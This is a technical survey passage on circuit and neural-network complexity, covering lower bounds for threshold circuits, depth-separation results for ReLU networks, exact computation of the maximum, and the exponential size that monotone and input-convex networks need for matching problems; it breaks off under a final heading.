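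The natural proofs barrier also doesn't explain the difficulty at network depths 4 and 5. These correspond to threshold circuits of depth 2 and 3, for which no candidate pseudorandom function family is known. So a fairly ordinary proof might exist, but nobody has found one.

### Threshold circuits in 2026

The best lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth 2 and 3 are small powers of the number $n$ of input bits. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ allows circuits whose size is any fixed power of $n$, so even a lower bound of $n^{100}$ wouldn't show that a function is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. In the table, a wire is a connection between two gates or between an input and a gate.

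| Circuits | Where the hard function lies | Lower bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, any weights | $\mathsf{P}$ | about $n^{1.5}$ gates and $n^{2.5}$ wires | Kane and Williams |
| Depth 2, any weights | $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ | $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ | Chen, Tal and Wang |
| Depth 3, polynomial weights | $\mathsf{P}$ | about $n^{1.5}$ gates | Kane and Williams |
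| Any fixed depth $\ell$ | $\mathsf{P}$ (parity) | $n^{1+c^{-\ell}}$ wires, for some $c > 1$ | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks |

Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the depth-3 bound in 2016. For $n = 1{,}000$, it is about 32,000 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* extended the bound in 2026 to depth-3 networks of sigmoid neurons with polynomial weights, provided that the outputs for 0 and 1 differ by at least $1/\text{poly}(n)$. Most of the original proof had to change because fixing most of the inputs at random turns many threshold gates into constants, but a sigmoid neuron keeps varying slightly.

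Chen and colleagues used Williams's "algorithmic method", which derives lower bounds from an algorithm that estimates the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. For a circuit with $n$ inputs, the algorithm must take noticeably less time than the $2^n$ steps of trying them all. If every function in $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ had small circuits of the given type, one could guess a small circuit that describes a long computation and use the algorithm to check the guess. This would speed up all nondeterministic computations of exponential length, contradicting a theorem that such computations can solve more problems when given more time. The natural-proofs barrier doesn't directly apply because the method doesn't start from a property that random functions share.

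Earlier algorithms could handle circuits with fewer than about $n^2$ gates. To get past this limit, Chen and colleagues left a small set of inputs free and fixed the rest. Most ways of fixing them make so many bottom gates constant that the number still varying drops by a factor of almost $\sqrt n$, so a circuit with $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates shrinks to fewer than $n^2$. Fixing the inputs in every possible way produces exponentially many smaller circuits, too many to analyse one by one. But about $n^{10\log n}$ polynomials are enough to approximate all of them, so the algorithm analyses each polynomial once and looks up the results.

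In August 2026, Nag proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* that some function in $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ needs on the order of $n^3/\log^{12} n$ wires at depth 2, even if the circuit only has to be right slightly more often than chance. A gate can have up to $n$ input wires, so this result implies a lower bound of only about $n^2$ gates, which is weaker than Chen and colleagues' bound on gates. Their bound implies only about $n^{2.5}$ wires.

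Results by AI systems have since changed neighbouring parts of the field. OpenAI constructed a polynomial-time function that needs more than $2^{C\sqrt n}$ gates, for every constant $C$, in depth-3 circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the previous bound had stood for four decades. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) reports that Chukhin, and Li and Zhong, soon proved similar bounds for every fixed depth. The new bounds don't carry over to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because these circuits are much weaker than threshold circuits. At any fixed depth, they need exponentially many gates to compute parity, which threshold circuits compute with about $n$ gates in two layers.

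The new 3-SAT algorithms are too slow for circuits with $n^2$ threshold gates, let alone circuits of all polynomial sizes, although they seem more relevant because the algorithmic method depends on faster algorithms. Translating a circuit with $s$ two-input gates into a 3-SAT problem takes about $s$ variables, and the algorithms then need time $2^{o(s)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $s$. This is faster than the $2^n$ steps of trying every input only if $s$ is barely larger than $n$. A single threshold gate with $n$ inputs already takes at least about $n$ two-input gates, so $s$ is too large for circuits with $n^2$ such gates.

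### A barrier is not an upper bound

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues implies only that a proof of hardness would be difficult to find, not that four layers are enough. Complexity theorists generally expect that some functions in $\mathsf{P}$ are hard at every fixed depth. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) that it would be "incredibly surprising" if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits could compute everything in $\mathsf{P}$.

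If some function $f$ in $\mathsf{P}$ is not in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, then some polynomial-time benign functions are hard at every fixed depth, at least in the $L_\infty$ sense. Extending $f$ from bits to the cube as before gives one. A constant-depth, polynomial-size network that came within $\tfrac13$ of the extension everywhere would determine $f$ on every string of bits. By a result that Vardi and Shamir derive from work of Wolfgang Maass, a constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit could then compute $f$, contradicting the assumption that $f$ is not in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

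Hardness in $L_2$ requires a function that is hard on average. One candidate is the product of $n$ permutations of five objects, applied one after another. Seven bits can encode each of the 120 such permutations, and the output can be the product's position in a fixed list of them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates can solve in depth of order $\log n$. Most complexity theorists expect $\mathsf{NC}^1$ to be larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

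If the problem is hard for constant-depth circuits at all, it is hard on average. Given any list $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with product $G$, choose random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and form the list

$$g_1r_1,\;\; r_1^{-1}g_2r_2,\;\; r_2^{-1}g_3r_3,\;\; \dots,\;\; r_{n-1}^{-1}g_nr_n .$$

Each $r_i$ cancels with the $r_i^{-1}$ that follows it, so the product of the new list is $Gr_n$, and multiplying by $r_n^{-1}$ recovers $G$. The new list is uniformly random, whatever the original list was, and the extra steps need only constant depth. As with inner product, a constant-depth network that is right on 99% of lists would therefore give one that is right on every list.

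Placing the encoded lists in small cubes at the corners, as for inner product, turns this problem into a polynomial-time benign function. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \ne \mathsf{NC}^1$, polynomial-size networks of any fixed depth cannot approximate this function in $L_2$. Networks of logarithmic depth can approximate it by multiplying neighbouring permutations in pairs, which halves the list each round, so a list of 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds.

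Proving the opposite, that some fixed depth is enough for every polynomial-time benign function, would be at least as surprising, because it would imply $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$.

The permutation problem also illustrates a limit of transformers, the networks behind current language models, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved in 2022 that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate an idealized transformer. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \ne \mathsf{NC}^1$, no such transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can multiply permutation lists of every length in a single pass. Intermediate reasoning steps add depth, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words before answering can apply up to about 100,000 layers in sequence. For the permutation problem,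 it can write the running product after each entry, so that each pass needs only one multiplication. The limit concerns how the required depth or size grows with input length, so it doesn't determine the length at which a particular model fails.

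## Exponential gaps at every depth, and what they give up

In *Every Layer Counts* (August 2026), Safran proved an exponential gap between depth $k$ and depth $k+1$ for every fixed $k \ge 2$, if the inputs may lie exponentially far from the origin. Before that, in every known exponential gap between two fixed depths, the shallower network had depth 2.

For all $d \ge 2$ and $k \ge 2$, the theorem gives an input distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and a function $f_{k,d}$ with values in $[0,1]$ and Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network of depth $k+1$ and width at most $Cd^4$ computes $f_{k,d}$ exactly, where $C$ is a fixed constant. Every ReLU network of depth $k$ and width at most

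$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

has a mean squared error of at least $\tfrac1{24}$, however large its weights. The constant $\tfrac12$, which takes no hidden neurons, has a mean squared error of $\tfrac1{12}$.

### Removing one layer at a time

The proof starts from the tent function $1 - |x_1|$, with inputs uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. A network of depth 1 has no hidden layer, so it computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The best such approximation to the tent is the constant $\tfrac12$, with a mean squared error of $\tfrac1{12}$.

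Each further step makes $2^d$ tiny copies of the previous function and places one near each corner of a cube. A random input for the new function comes from choosing a corner at random, then drawing a point in the copy there from the previous step's distribution. If the previous function was hard for networks of one depth, the new function is hard for networks of the next depth.

To see why, suppose a network has $w$ neurons in its first hidden layer, each of which bends along one hyperplane. If the copies are arranged so that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of them, the first layer bends inside at most $wd$ copies. On any other copy, each first-layer neuron either outputs 0 throughout or outputs its weighted sum throughout, so the whole layer is linear there and the next layer can absorb it into its own weights. This leaves a network with one layer fewer, which must approximate a copy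 of a function that is hard for networks of that depth.

Repeating this $k-1$ times leads back to the tent and a network without hidden layers. Let $p = wd/2^d$. At each step at least a fraction $1-p$ of the copies survives, so no such network can have a mean squared error below

$$\frac{(1-p)^{k-1}}{12}.$$

This is at least $\tfrac1{24}$ for every width $w$ that the theorem allows.

The deeper network uses its extra layer to magnify whichever copy the input is in. If the copy near corner $\mathbf{s}$ has its centre at $\mathbf{q_s}$ and is smaller than the original by a factor $r$, the layer computes a map $S$ with

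$$S(\mathbf{q_s} + r\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u}$$

for every corner $\mathbf{s}$ and every $\mathbf{u}$ in $[-1,1]^d$. Consider one coordinate of an input near a corner where that coordinate is 0.5. Let the centre of the copy be at 0.503, let $r = 0.01$, and let the position inside the copy be $u = 0.7$. The coordinate is then $0.503 + 0.007 = 0.51$. The layer subtracts the displacement 0.003 and the rounded value 0.5, which leaves 0.007, and dividing by $r$ returns 0.7. The following layers can then treat the input as an input to the previous function.

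### Why the corners have to move

Safran moves the copies slightly off the corners of a cube so that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of them. This is the smallest possible bound, since any $d$ points in $d$ dimensions lie on a common hyperplane. If the copies sat exactly at the corners, with coordinates $\pm\tfrac12$, the hyperplane $x_1 = \tfrac12$ would pass through half of them. A single neuron could then bend inside half the copies, and the argument would fail.

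A single layer of polynomial width must be able to compute these $2^d$ displacements. Safran draws random subsets of the coordinates and gives each corner a list of signs, one per subset. Each sign depends on whether the corner has an even or odd number of negative coordinates in that subset. With about $5.5d^3$ subsets, the lists of any $d+1$ corners are linearly independent. A fixed matrix $B$ with very small entries then turns each list into a displacement.

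For any $d+1$ corners, a determinant is zero exactly when the moved points lie on a common hyperplane. This determinant is a polynomial in the entries of $B$, and it isn't the zero polynomial because the lists are independent. The product of all these determinants is therefore a non-zero polynomial, and its degree is below $2^{d(d+2)}$. Such a polynomial can't vanish on an entire grid with more than $2^{d(d+2)}$ values per entry, so some $B$ on the grid makes every determinant non-zero.

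A zigzag with $2d$ neurons computes each sign, so the layer has on the order of $d \cdot d^3 = d^4$ neurons. The zigzag is flat around the whole numbers, so the displacement is constant throughout each copy.

The grid also determines how small the copies must be. The entries have about $d^2$ binary digits, so each determinant is a fraction whose denominator has about $d^3$ digits. The determinant is non-zero but may be as small as $2^{-\mathcal{O}(d^3)}$, so some set of $d+1$ centres may almost lie on a hyperplane. The copies must be small enough for that hyperplane to miss at least one of them, so $r$ is of order $2^{-C_0d^3}$ for a constant $C_0$.

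### Depth 3 against depth 4 in numbers

For $k = 3$, the error bound holds for depth-3 networks of width up to $2^d/(4d)$. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, but following the constants through the proof gives a depth-4 network of width about $11d^3(d+1)$.

| $d$ | Depth 3: error at least $\tfrac1{24}$ up to this width | Depth 4: this width is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13,107 | 1.9 million |
| 30 | 8.9 million | 9.3 million |
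| 40 | 6.9 billion | 29 million |

At $d = 20$ the theorem shows no advantage from the fourth layer, because a depth-3 network as wide as the depth-4 one is far too wide for the lower bound to apply. The lower bound first exceeds the upper bound at $d = 31$. At $d = 40$, a depth-3 network of width 29 million bends inside at most 0.11% of the copies at each step. Its root mean squared error is at least 0.2883, so it can do little better than the constant $\tfrac12$, whose error is 0.2887. The same width is exactly sufficient at depth 4.

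### The price: an exponential scale

Shrinking a function makes it steeper. After $k-1$ rounds of copying inside the unit cube, the Lipschitz constant may be as large as $(4/r)^{k-1}$. Safran reduces it to 1 by stretching the input space by the same factor, which moves every possible input to a distance of $2^{\Theta((k-1)d^3)}$ from the origin. (Here $\Theta$ means that the exponent lies between two constant multiples of $(k-1)d^3$.) For $d = 20$, each round of copying multiplies this distance by more than $2^{8000}$. Double-precision numbers only go up to about $2^{1024}$, so a computer could not store the inputs in that format.

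The circuit barrier of Vardi and Shamir does not apply, because it requires nearly all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. One layer of ramps would need exponentially many neurons to read a coordinate over a range of $2^{d^3}$.

Rescaling the inputs or outputs can only move the exponential factor from one quantity to another. Let $R$ be the radius of the domain, $L$ the Lipschitz constant, and $I$ the difference between the function's largest and smallest values. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio $RL/I$, which is $2^{\Theta(d^3)}$ for the target that separates depths 3 and 4, and of order $2^m$ for a sawtooth made by composing $m$ tent maps.

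Nobody knows whether an exponential gap in $L_2$ is still possible when this ratio is polynomial. The circuit barrier applies to such gaps for $k \ge 4$, so the natural place to look for one is between depth 3 and depth 4.

### Does the target count as efficiently computable?

A simple method evaluates the target once it is scaled back to the unit cube. The method rounds the input to the nearest corner, subtracts the corner and its displacement, and divides by $r$. It does this $k-1$ times in all, then evaluates the tent. This takes polynomial time if the method receives enough digits.

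The required number of digits is polynomial in $d$ but large. For $d = 20$ and $k = 3$, more than 16,000 binary digits of each coordinate only identify the two corners chosen along the way, and the function's value depends on the digits after those. An algorithm that reads $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$ digits per coordinate, as in the definition of a benign function, can't do noticeably better than answering $\tfrac12$.

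The proof also gives no rule for producing the subsets and the matrix $B$. It shows only that suitable ones exist for each $d$. They can, however, be chosen at random. If the grid for $B$ is finer by a factor of $2^{100}$, a random matrix on it fails with probability at most $2^{-100}$, and with somewhat more subsets the lists of signs are also almost certain to be independent. Choosing both at random once for each $d$ therefore almost certainly gives a polynomial-time method for that $d$. This method is non-uniform, closer to $\mathsf{P/poly}$, where each input length may have its own circuit, than to a single program for all dimensions.

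So the hierarchy answers the opening question at each fixed depth only if "efficiently computable" allows polynomially many digits of input. Telgarsky's sawtooth $f_d$ already gave that answer, since it has a fast algorithm and is hard at every fixed depth. But a small network for $f_d$ needs more layers as $d$ grows, whereas one extra layer is enough for Safran's functions.

### Exact computation on an ordinary cube

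The exponential scale disappears if the network has to equal the target at every point. Safran also constructs a function $g_d$ with Lipschitz constant at most $2\sqrt d$ that takes every value from 0 to 1 on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. A depth-4 network whose hidden layers have at most $Cd^4$, $2d$ and 1 neurons computes it. Any depth-3 network that agrees with $g_d$ throughout the interior of the cube needs at least

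$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{d}$$

neurons in its first hidden layer, again with unrestricted weights. For $d = 40$ this is nearly 14 billion, compared with about 29 million in the widest layer at depth 4. The ratio $RL/I$ is at most $2d$.

The proof uses the same property that prevents depth-2 networks from computing the maximum of three numbers. The function $\max\{0, x, y\}$ bends along three half-lines that end at the origin. A depth-2 network is a sum of neurons that each bend along a full line, and the change of slope across such a line is the same everywhere on it. The network's bends therefore can't end at the origin, so no depth-2 network equals $\max\{0,x,y\}$ on any neighbourhood of the origin.

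The function

$$t_d(\mathbf{x}) = [1 - |x_1| - \dots - |x_d|]_+$$

has $2^{d-1}$ points where a crease ends in this way. Their first $d-1$ coordinates are $\pm\tfrac{1}{d-1}$ and their last coordinate is 0. The term $|x_d|$ makes a crease along $x_d = 0$, and this crease stops at each of these points because $t_d$ is 0 beyond them. If a depth-3 network computed $t_d$ without a first-layer neuron bending at one of these points, the first layer would be linear nearby. Merging it into the next layer would give a depth-2 network for the neighbourhood, which cannot exist.

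This doesn't force many neurons for $t_d$ itself, because all the points lie on the hyperplane $x_d = 0$. Safran therefore moves them with the same kind of displacement as before, keeping the function unchanged around each point. In the resulting function $g_d$, any hyperplane contains at most $d$ of the points, which gives the lower bound.

The hardness vanishes as soon as a small error is acceptable. The displacement moves each coordinate by at most $1/(32d(d-1))$, and $t_d$ changes by no more than the sum of the changes in its coordinates. So $t_d$ and $g_d$ differ by at most

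$$\frac{1}{32(d-1)}$$

at any point. A depth-3 network computes $t_d$ exactly with $2d$ neurons in its first hidden layer, which give the absolute values, and one in its second. For $d = 40$, these 81 hidden neurons come within 0.0009 of $g_d$ everywhere. Smaller displacements would make the two functions closer still without weakening the exact lower bound.

### Square roots of primes

With 0/1 inputs, exact computation can require depth that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Neil Krishnan and Elchanan Mossel proved this in June 2026 in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*. Their function assigns the square root of the $i$-th prime $p_i$ to bit $x_i$ and multiplies the roots whose bits are 1:

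$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} \sqrt{p_i}.$$

For $\mathbf{x} = (1,0,1)$ the value is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt5 = \sqrt{10}$.

A network with $n$ hidden layers multiplies in one root at a time. If $a$ is the product so far and $M$ is a number larger than any product that can occur, the next product is

$$[a - Mx_i]_+ + [\sqrt{p_i}\,a - M(1 - x_i)]_+ .$$

When $x_i = 0$, the second term is 0 and the first is $a$. When $x_i = 1$, the first is 0 and the second is $\sqrt{p_i}\,a$. The construction needs two neurons per layer if later layers can read the inputs directly. In a strictly layered network, copying the unread bits forward raises the width to about $n+1$.

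The lower bound comes from counting paths. For a given input, each neuron is either off or passes on its weighted sum, so the output is a sum over paths from the inputs and constants to the output neuron. A path contributes the product of its weights if it starts at a value of 1 and all its neurons are active, and 0 otherwise. The weights therefore determine a fixed list of numbers, one for each path, and every output of the network is the sum of some subset of that list. A network of depth $k$ and width $w \ge n$ has on the order of $w^k$ paths.

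The $2^n$ values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, by a theorem that Abram Besicovitch proved in 1940. No combination of them with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. For $n = 2$ the values are $1, \sqrt2, \sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$. If all four were sums of some of three fixed numbers, they would satisfy such a relation, so a network for them needs at least four paths. In general

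$$w^k \ge c\,2^n$$

for a constant $c > 0$. With $n = 100$, depth 4 takes a width of roughly $2^{25}$, or 34 million, and depth 10 a width of roughly 1,000. Polynomial width requires depth of at least order $n/\log n$. The bound doesn't separate neighbouring depths, because at depth $n$ it allows constant width.

This hardness also depends entirely on requiring the network to compute $P$ exactly. The logarithm of $P(\mathbf{x})$ is a sum of fixed numbers selected by the bits. Threshold circuits of constant depth and size polynomial in $n$ and $N$ can add these numbers and compute the exponential of the sum from the first terms of its power series, which gives the first $N$ binary digits of $P$. The inputs are already bits, so a ReLU network of constant depth and polynomial size can also compute $P$ to within, for example, $2^{-n^2}$.

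Krishnan and Mossel propose looking for a function whose values remain independent in a stronger sense, so that even rounded values could not come from a small set of path weights. They point out that finding such a function would also prove a new lower bound for threshold circuits.

### The maximum

Most work on exact depth concerns the maximum of $n$ numbers, because every continuous piecewise-linear function of $n-1$ variables can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of $n$ weighted sums of its inputs. A network can compute the maximum with $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers by comparing the numbers in pairs, as in a tournament. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network with fewer hidden layers can compute it.

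Hertrich later helped to refute the conjecture with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers using two hidden layers. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended this result by computer search, eventually to 12 numbers. In October, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers for every $n$, and hence every continuous piecewise-linear function. AI models contributed substantially to both of the paper's proofs, and Claude Code formalized one of them in the proof assistant Lean.

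The construction writes the maximum as a combination of functions of the form

$$\Big[\ell_0(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_i\, [\ell_i(\mathbf{x})]_+\Big]_+ ,$$

where each $\ell_i$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a remainder that involves only maxima of fewer numbers. Each of these functions has two hidden layers, and the same step applies to the remainder. At depth 3, unlimited width thus makes every exact ReLU function available, including $g_d$. Safran's depth-4 advantage for $g_d$ is a difference in size only.

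The known depth-3 networks for the maximum of $n$ numbers are very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives one with $\binom{n}{2} + n + 1$ neurons in the first hidden layer and $2^{\mathcal{O}(n\log n)}$ in the second. For ten numbers, the formulas give 56 and about 1.25 trillion neurons, respectively. A tournament has depth 5 for ten numbers and needs only 31 hidden neurons.

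The best lower bound is far smaller. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that depth 3 requires width of about $n^2/8$, and that depth $k$ requires at least

$$0.1\,n^{1 + 1/(2^{k-2}-1)}$$

for $3 \le k \le \log_2\log_2 n$. The proof again merges the first layer into the next. For depth 3, it first adjusts the network, at most doubling its width, so that the constants vanish and every first-layer neuron has non-zero weights on at least two inputs. It then crosses out one such pair of inputs for each neuron. If the layer has fewer than about $n^2/4$ neurons after the doubling, a theorem about graphs guarantees three inputs among which no pair is crossed out. Every first-layer neuron then depends on at least one input outside these three. Setting the other inputs to suitable, extremely negative values keeps each neuron permanently on or off,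 and the remaining depth-2 network would have to compute the maximum of three numbers.

For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives a width of about 125,000. Zimmermann's first layer matches it up to a constant factor, but nobody has shown that the second layer must be exponentially wide.

Two hidden layers are enough only if the weights may be fractions. If all the weights must be whole numbers, the tournament's depth is optimal. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, showed that no network with two hidden layers and whole-number weights computes the maximum of six numbers, but some such network computes twice that maximum.

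If a small average error is acceptable, depth 3 is cheap. For numbers between 0 and 1 and a large constant $K$, take

$$N(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[x_i - K\sum_{j \ne i}\, [x_j - x_i]_+\Big]_+ .$$

If the largest number exceeds all the others by more than $1/K$, the terms for the others are all zero and the output is exact. For ten uniformly random numbers and $K = 1{,}000{,}000$, the two largest are within $1/K$ of each other about once in 100,000 inputs. The network has 100 neurons in the first hidden layer and 10 in the second, and its root mean squared error is below 0.004.

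## Networks without negative weights: the example of matching

Polynomial-size networks of unrestricted depth can approximate every polynomial-time benign function. This is no longer true if the networks cannot subtract, even for functions that networks without subtraction can represent. The standard example is the maximum total weight of a matching in a graph, which requires exponentially many neurons without subtraction, at any depth.

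### Two restrictions on the weights

A monotone network has no negative weights, so raising an input never lowers the output. An input-convex network may have negative weights only on connections from the inputs, and these connections can lead to any layer. Its output is a convex function of the inputs, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or applying $[\cdot]_+$ to a convex function, gives a convex function. Engineers use these networks when they know in advance that the target is monotone or convex.

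Monotone ReLU networks are very weak. Raising $x_2$ can only switch neurons on, so the slope of the output in $x_1$ never falls as $x_2$ rises. Every such network $N$ therefore satisfies

$$N(1,1) - N(0,1) \;\ge\; N(1,0) - N(0,0).$$

For the maximum of two numbers, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The network's errors at these four points must add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least $\tfrac14$, whatever the network's size. An input-convex network can compute the maximum as $x_2 + [x_1 - x_2]_+$.

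Lower bounds in this area usually concern maxout neurons, which output the larger of two weighted sums. A ReLU neuron is the special case in which one of the sums is 0, so the bounds also hold for ReLU networks with the same restriction on their weights. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, showed that input-convex maxout networks have no advantage over networks without negative weights for monotone targets, because one can remove their negative weights without adding neurons.

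### The heaviest matching

A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Take the complete graph on $n$ vertices, give each edge $e$ a weight $c_e$, and let $f(\mathbf{c})$ be the largest total weight of a matching. The function has $d = n(n-1)/2$ inputs. With four vertices and non-negative weights,

$$f(\mathbf{c}) = \max\{c_{12} + c_{34},\;\; c_{13} + c_{24},\;\; c_{14} + c_{23}\}.$$

If $c_{12} = 5$, $c_{34} = 1$, $c_{13} = 4$, $c_{24} = 3$ and $c_{14} = c_{23} = 2$, the three sums are 6, 7 and 4, so $f(\mathbf{c}) = 7$. The best matching leaves out the heaviest edge, so always taking the heaviest remaining edge doesn't find it.

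Trying every matching is too slow, since a complete graph on 20 vertices has 654,729,075 perfect matchings (those that cover every vertex). But Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965. A matching has at most $n/2$ edges, so $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt{n/2}$. The scaled function $2f/n$ is polynomial-time benign on $[0,1]^d$, and unrestricted networks of polynomial size can approximate it.

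### From a small network to a small polytope description

Hertrich and Loho proved that a monotone or input-convex network needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ neurons to compute $f$ exactly. Their proof turns the network into a list of linear inequalities.

Represent each matching by a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with a 1 for every edge in the matching and a 0 for every other edge. The matching polytope $P$ consists of all weighted averages of these vectors. A matching has total weight $\langle \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{x}\rangle$, and a linear function on a polytope is largest at a corner, so

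$$f(\mathbf{c}) = \max_{\mathbf{x} \in P} \langle \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{x}\rangle .$$

A function of this form is the support function of $P$.

Edmonds described $P$ by three kinds of inequality. No coordinate is negative, the coordinates of the edges at any vertex add up to at most 1, and those of the edges inside any odd set $U$ of vertices add up to at most $(|U|-1)/2$. The condition on odd sets is necessary because putting $\tfrac12$ on each edge of a triangle satisfies the other conditions but gives a total of $\tfrac32$, although a matching contains at most one of these edges. There are $2^{n-1}$ odd sets.

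Extra variables can shorten such a list. The condition $|x_1| + \dots + |x_m| \le 1$ stands for $2^m$ linear inequalities, one for each choice of signs. With extra variables $y_i$, the $2m+1$ inequalities

$$y_i \ge x_i, \qquad y_i \ge -x_i, \qquad y_1 + \dots + y_m \le 1$$

describe the same set of points $\mathbf{x}$. For $m = 20$ that is 41 inequalities instead of 1,048,576. Such a list is an extended formulation. Geometrically, it describes a polytope in more dimensions whose projection, or shadow, is the original one. The smallest number of inequalities that suffices is the extension complexity.

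Suppose an input-convex network with $s$ maxout neurons computes $f$. We give each neuron $v$ a variable $y_v$ and require it to be at least each of the neuron's two weighted sums, with earlier neurons' outputs replaced by their variables. In every solution, $y_v$ is at least the neuron's true output, because with non-negative weights, earlier variables that are too large can only increase later ones. The last variable $t$ is therefore at least $f(\mathbf{c})$, and it can take any such value. So $2s$ inequalities describe all pairs $(\mathbf{c}, t)$ with $t \ge f(\mathbf{c})$. The argument would fail with a negative weight between hidden neurons, because a variable that is too large could then allow a later one to be too small.

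A point $\mathbf{x}$ lies in $P$ exactly when $\langle \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{x}\rangle \le t$ for all of these pairs. By linear programming duality, this holds exactly when we can obtain $\langle \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{x}\rangle \le t$ by adding non-negative multiples of the $2s$ inequalities. We can therefore describe $P$ using the multipliers as extra variables, and the only inequalities needed are that the multipliers are non-negative. The extension complexity of $P$ is thus at most $2s$.

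Thomas Rothvoß had already proved that this extension complexity is $2^{\Omega(n)}$. His proof uses a table with a row for each odd set $U$ and a column for each perfect matching. Each entry is the number of the matching's edges that leave $U$, minus 1. By a theorem of Mihalis Yannakakis, if there is an extended formulation with $r$ inequalities, this table is a sum of $r$ simpler ones, in which each entry is the product of a non-negative number for its row and one for its column. The original table is 0 wherever exactly one edge leaves $U$, so the simpler tables must be 0 there too. Rothvoß showed that, apart from exponentially small contributions, the average entry of such a simpler table is larger by a factor of order $k^2$ where $k$ edges leave $U$ than where three do, while the original table's entries only grow from 2 to $k-1$. So the sum needs exponentially many of these small contributions.

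Edmonds' list gives an upper bound of about $2^n$ on the extension complexity. *Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity* (2026) lowers this bound to about $n^3 \cdot 1.5^n$. For a network with $d$ inputs, the lower bound on size is $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$.

### When an approximation is enough

Small errors don't remove the hardness. Hertrich and Loho proved that if the network's output always lies between $f(\mathbf{c})$ and $(1+\epsilon)f(\mathbf{c})$ for non-negative weights, it needs at least

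$$2^{\Omega(\min\{n,\,1/\epsilon\})}$$

neurons. For $\epsilon = 1/n$ this is as large as the bound for exact computation. For a fixed $\epsilon$ such as 0.01 the bound doesn't grow with $n$, so it doesn't rule out polynomial size.

A similar argument covers the $L_\infty$ error on the cube. Suppose an input-convex network $N$ is within $\delta$ of $f$ at every $\mathbf{c}$ in $[0,1]^d$, and consider the points $\mathbf{x}$ with non-negative coordinates that satisfy $\langle\mathbf{c},\mathbf{x}\rangle \le N(\mathbf{c}) + \delta$ for all these $\mathbf{c}$. They include all of $P$. Edmonds' conditions on vertices and odd sets have the form $\langle\mathbf{c},\mathbf{x}\rangle \le f(\mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ consists of 0s and 1s. For these $\mathbf{c}$, $N(\mathbf{c}) + \delta$ is at most $f(\mathbf{c}) + 2\delta$, which is at most $(1+2\delta)f(\mathbf{c})$ because $f(\mathbf{c})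 \ge 1$. The points therefore form a polytope between $P$ and $(1+2\delta)P$, and about $2s + 3d$ inequalities describe it. Rothvoß's theorem also covers polytopes this close to $P$, so $s$ is at least $2^{\Omega(\min\{n,1/\delta\})}$. With $\delta = 1/n$, input-convex networks need exponential size at every depth, while unrestricted networks reach the same accuracy with polynomial size.

### A small polytope description without a small network

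The assignment problem is to find the heaviest perfect matching in a bipartite graph with $n$ vertices on each side. The corresponding polytope consists of the $n \times n$ matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Its extension complexity is at most $n^2$, so the argument from extended formulations can't give an exponential bound.

Hertrich and Stargalla (2026) proved in *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* that monotone and input-convex networks still need $2^{\Omega(n)}$ neurons for this problem. They showed that a small network without subtraction would divide the $n!$ perfect matchings among few pieces. If the network's weights are whole numbers, all matchings in a piece pair the same $r$ vertices on the left with the same $r$ on the right, for some $r$ between $n/3$ and $2n/3$. A piece then contains at most $r!\,(n-r)!$ matchings, so there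 are at least $\binom{n}{n/3}$ pieces, which is about 30 million for $n = 30$.

Fractional weights make the count harder because the intermediate polytopes can have fractional corners. Hertrich and Stargalla proved that circuits of additions, maxima and multiplications by positive constants still need about $2^{0.918n}$ additions. Converting a monotone network into such a circuit can square its size, so the lower bound for networks is about $2^{0.46n}$.

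### What subtraction saves

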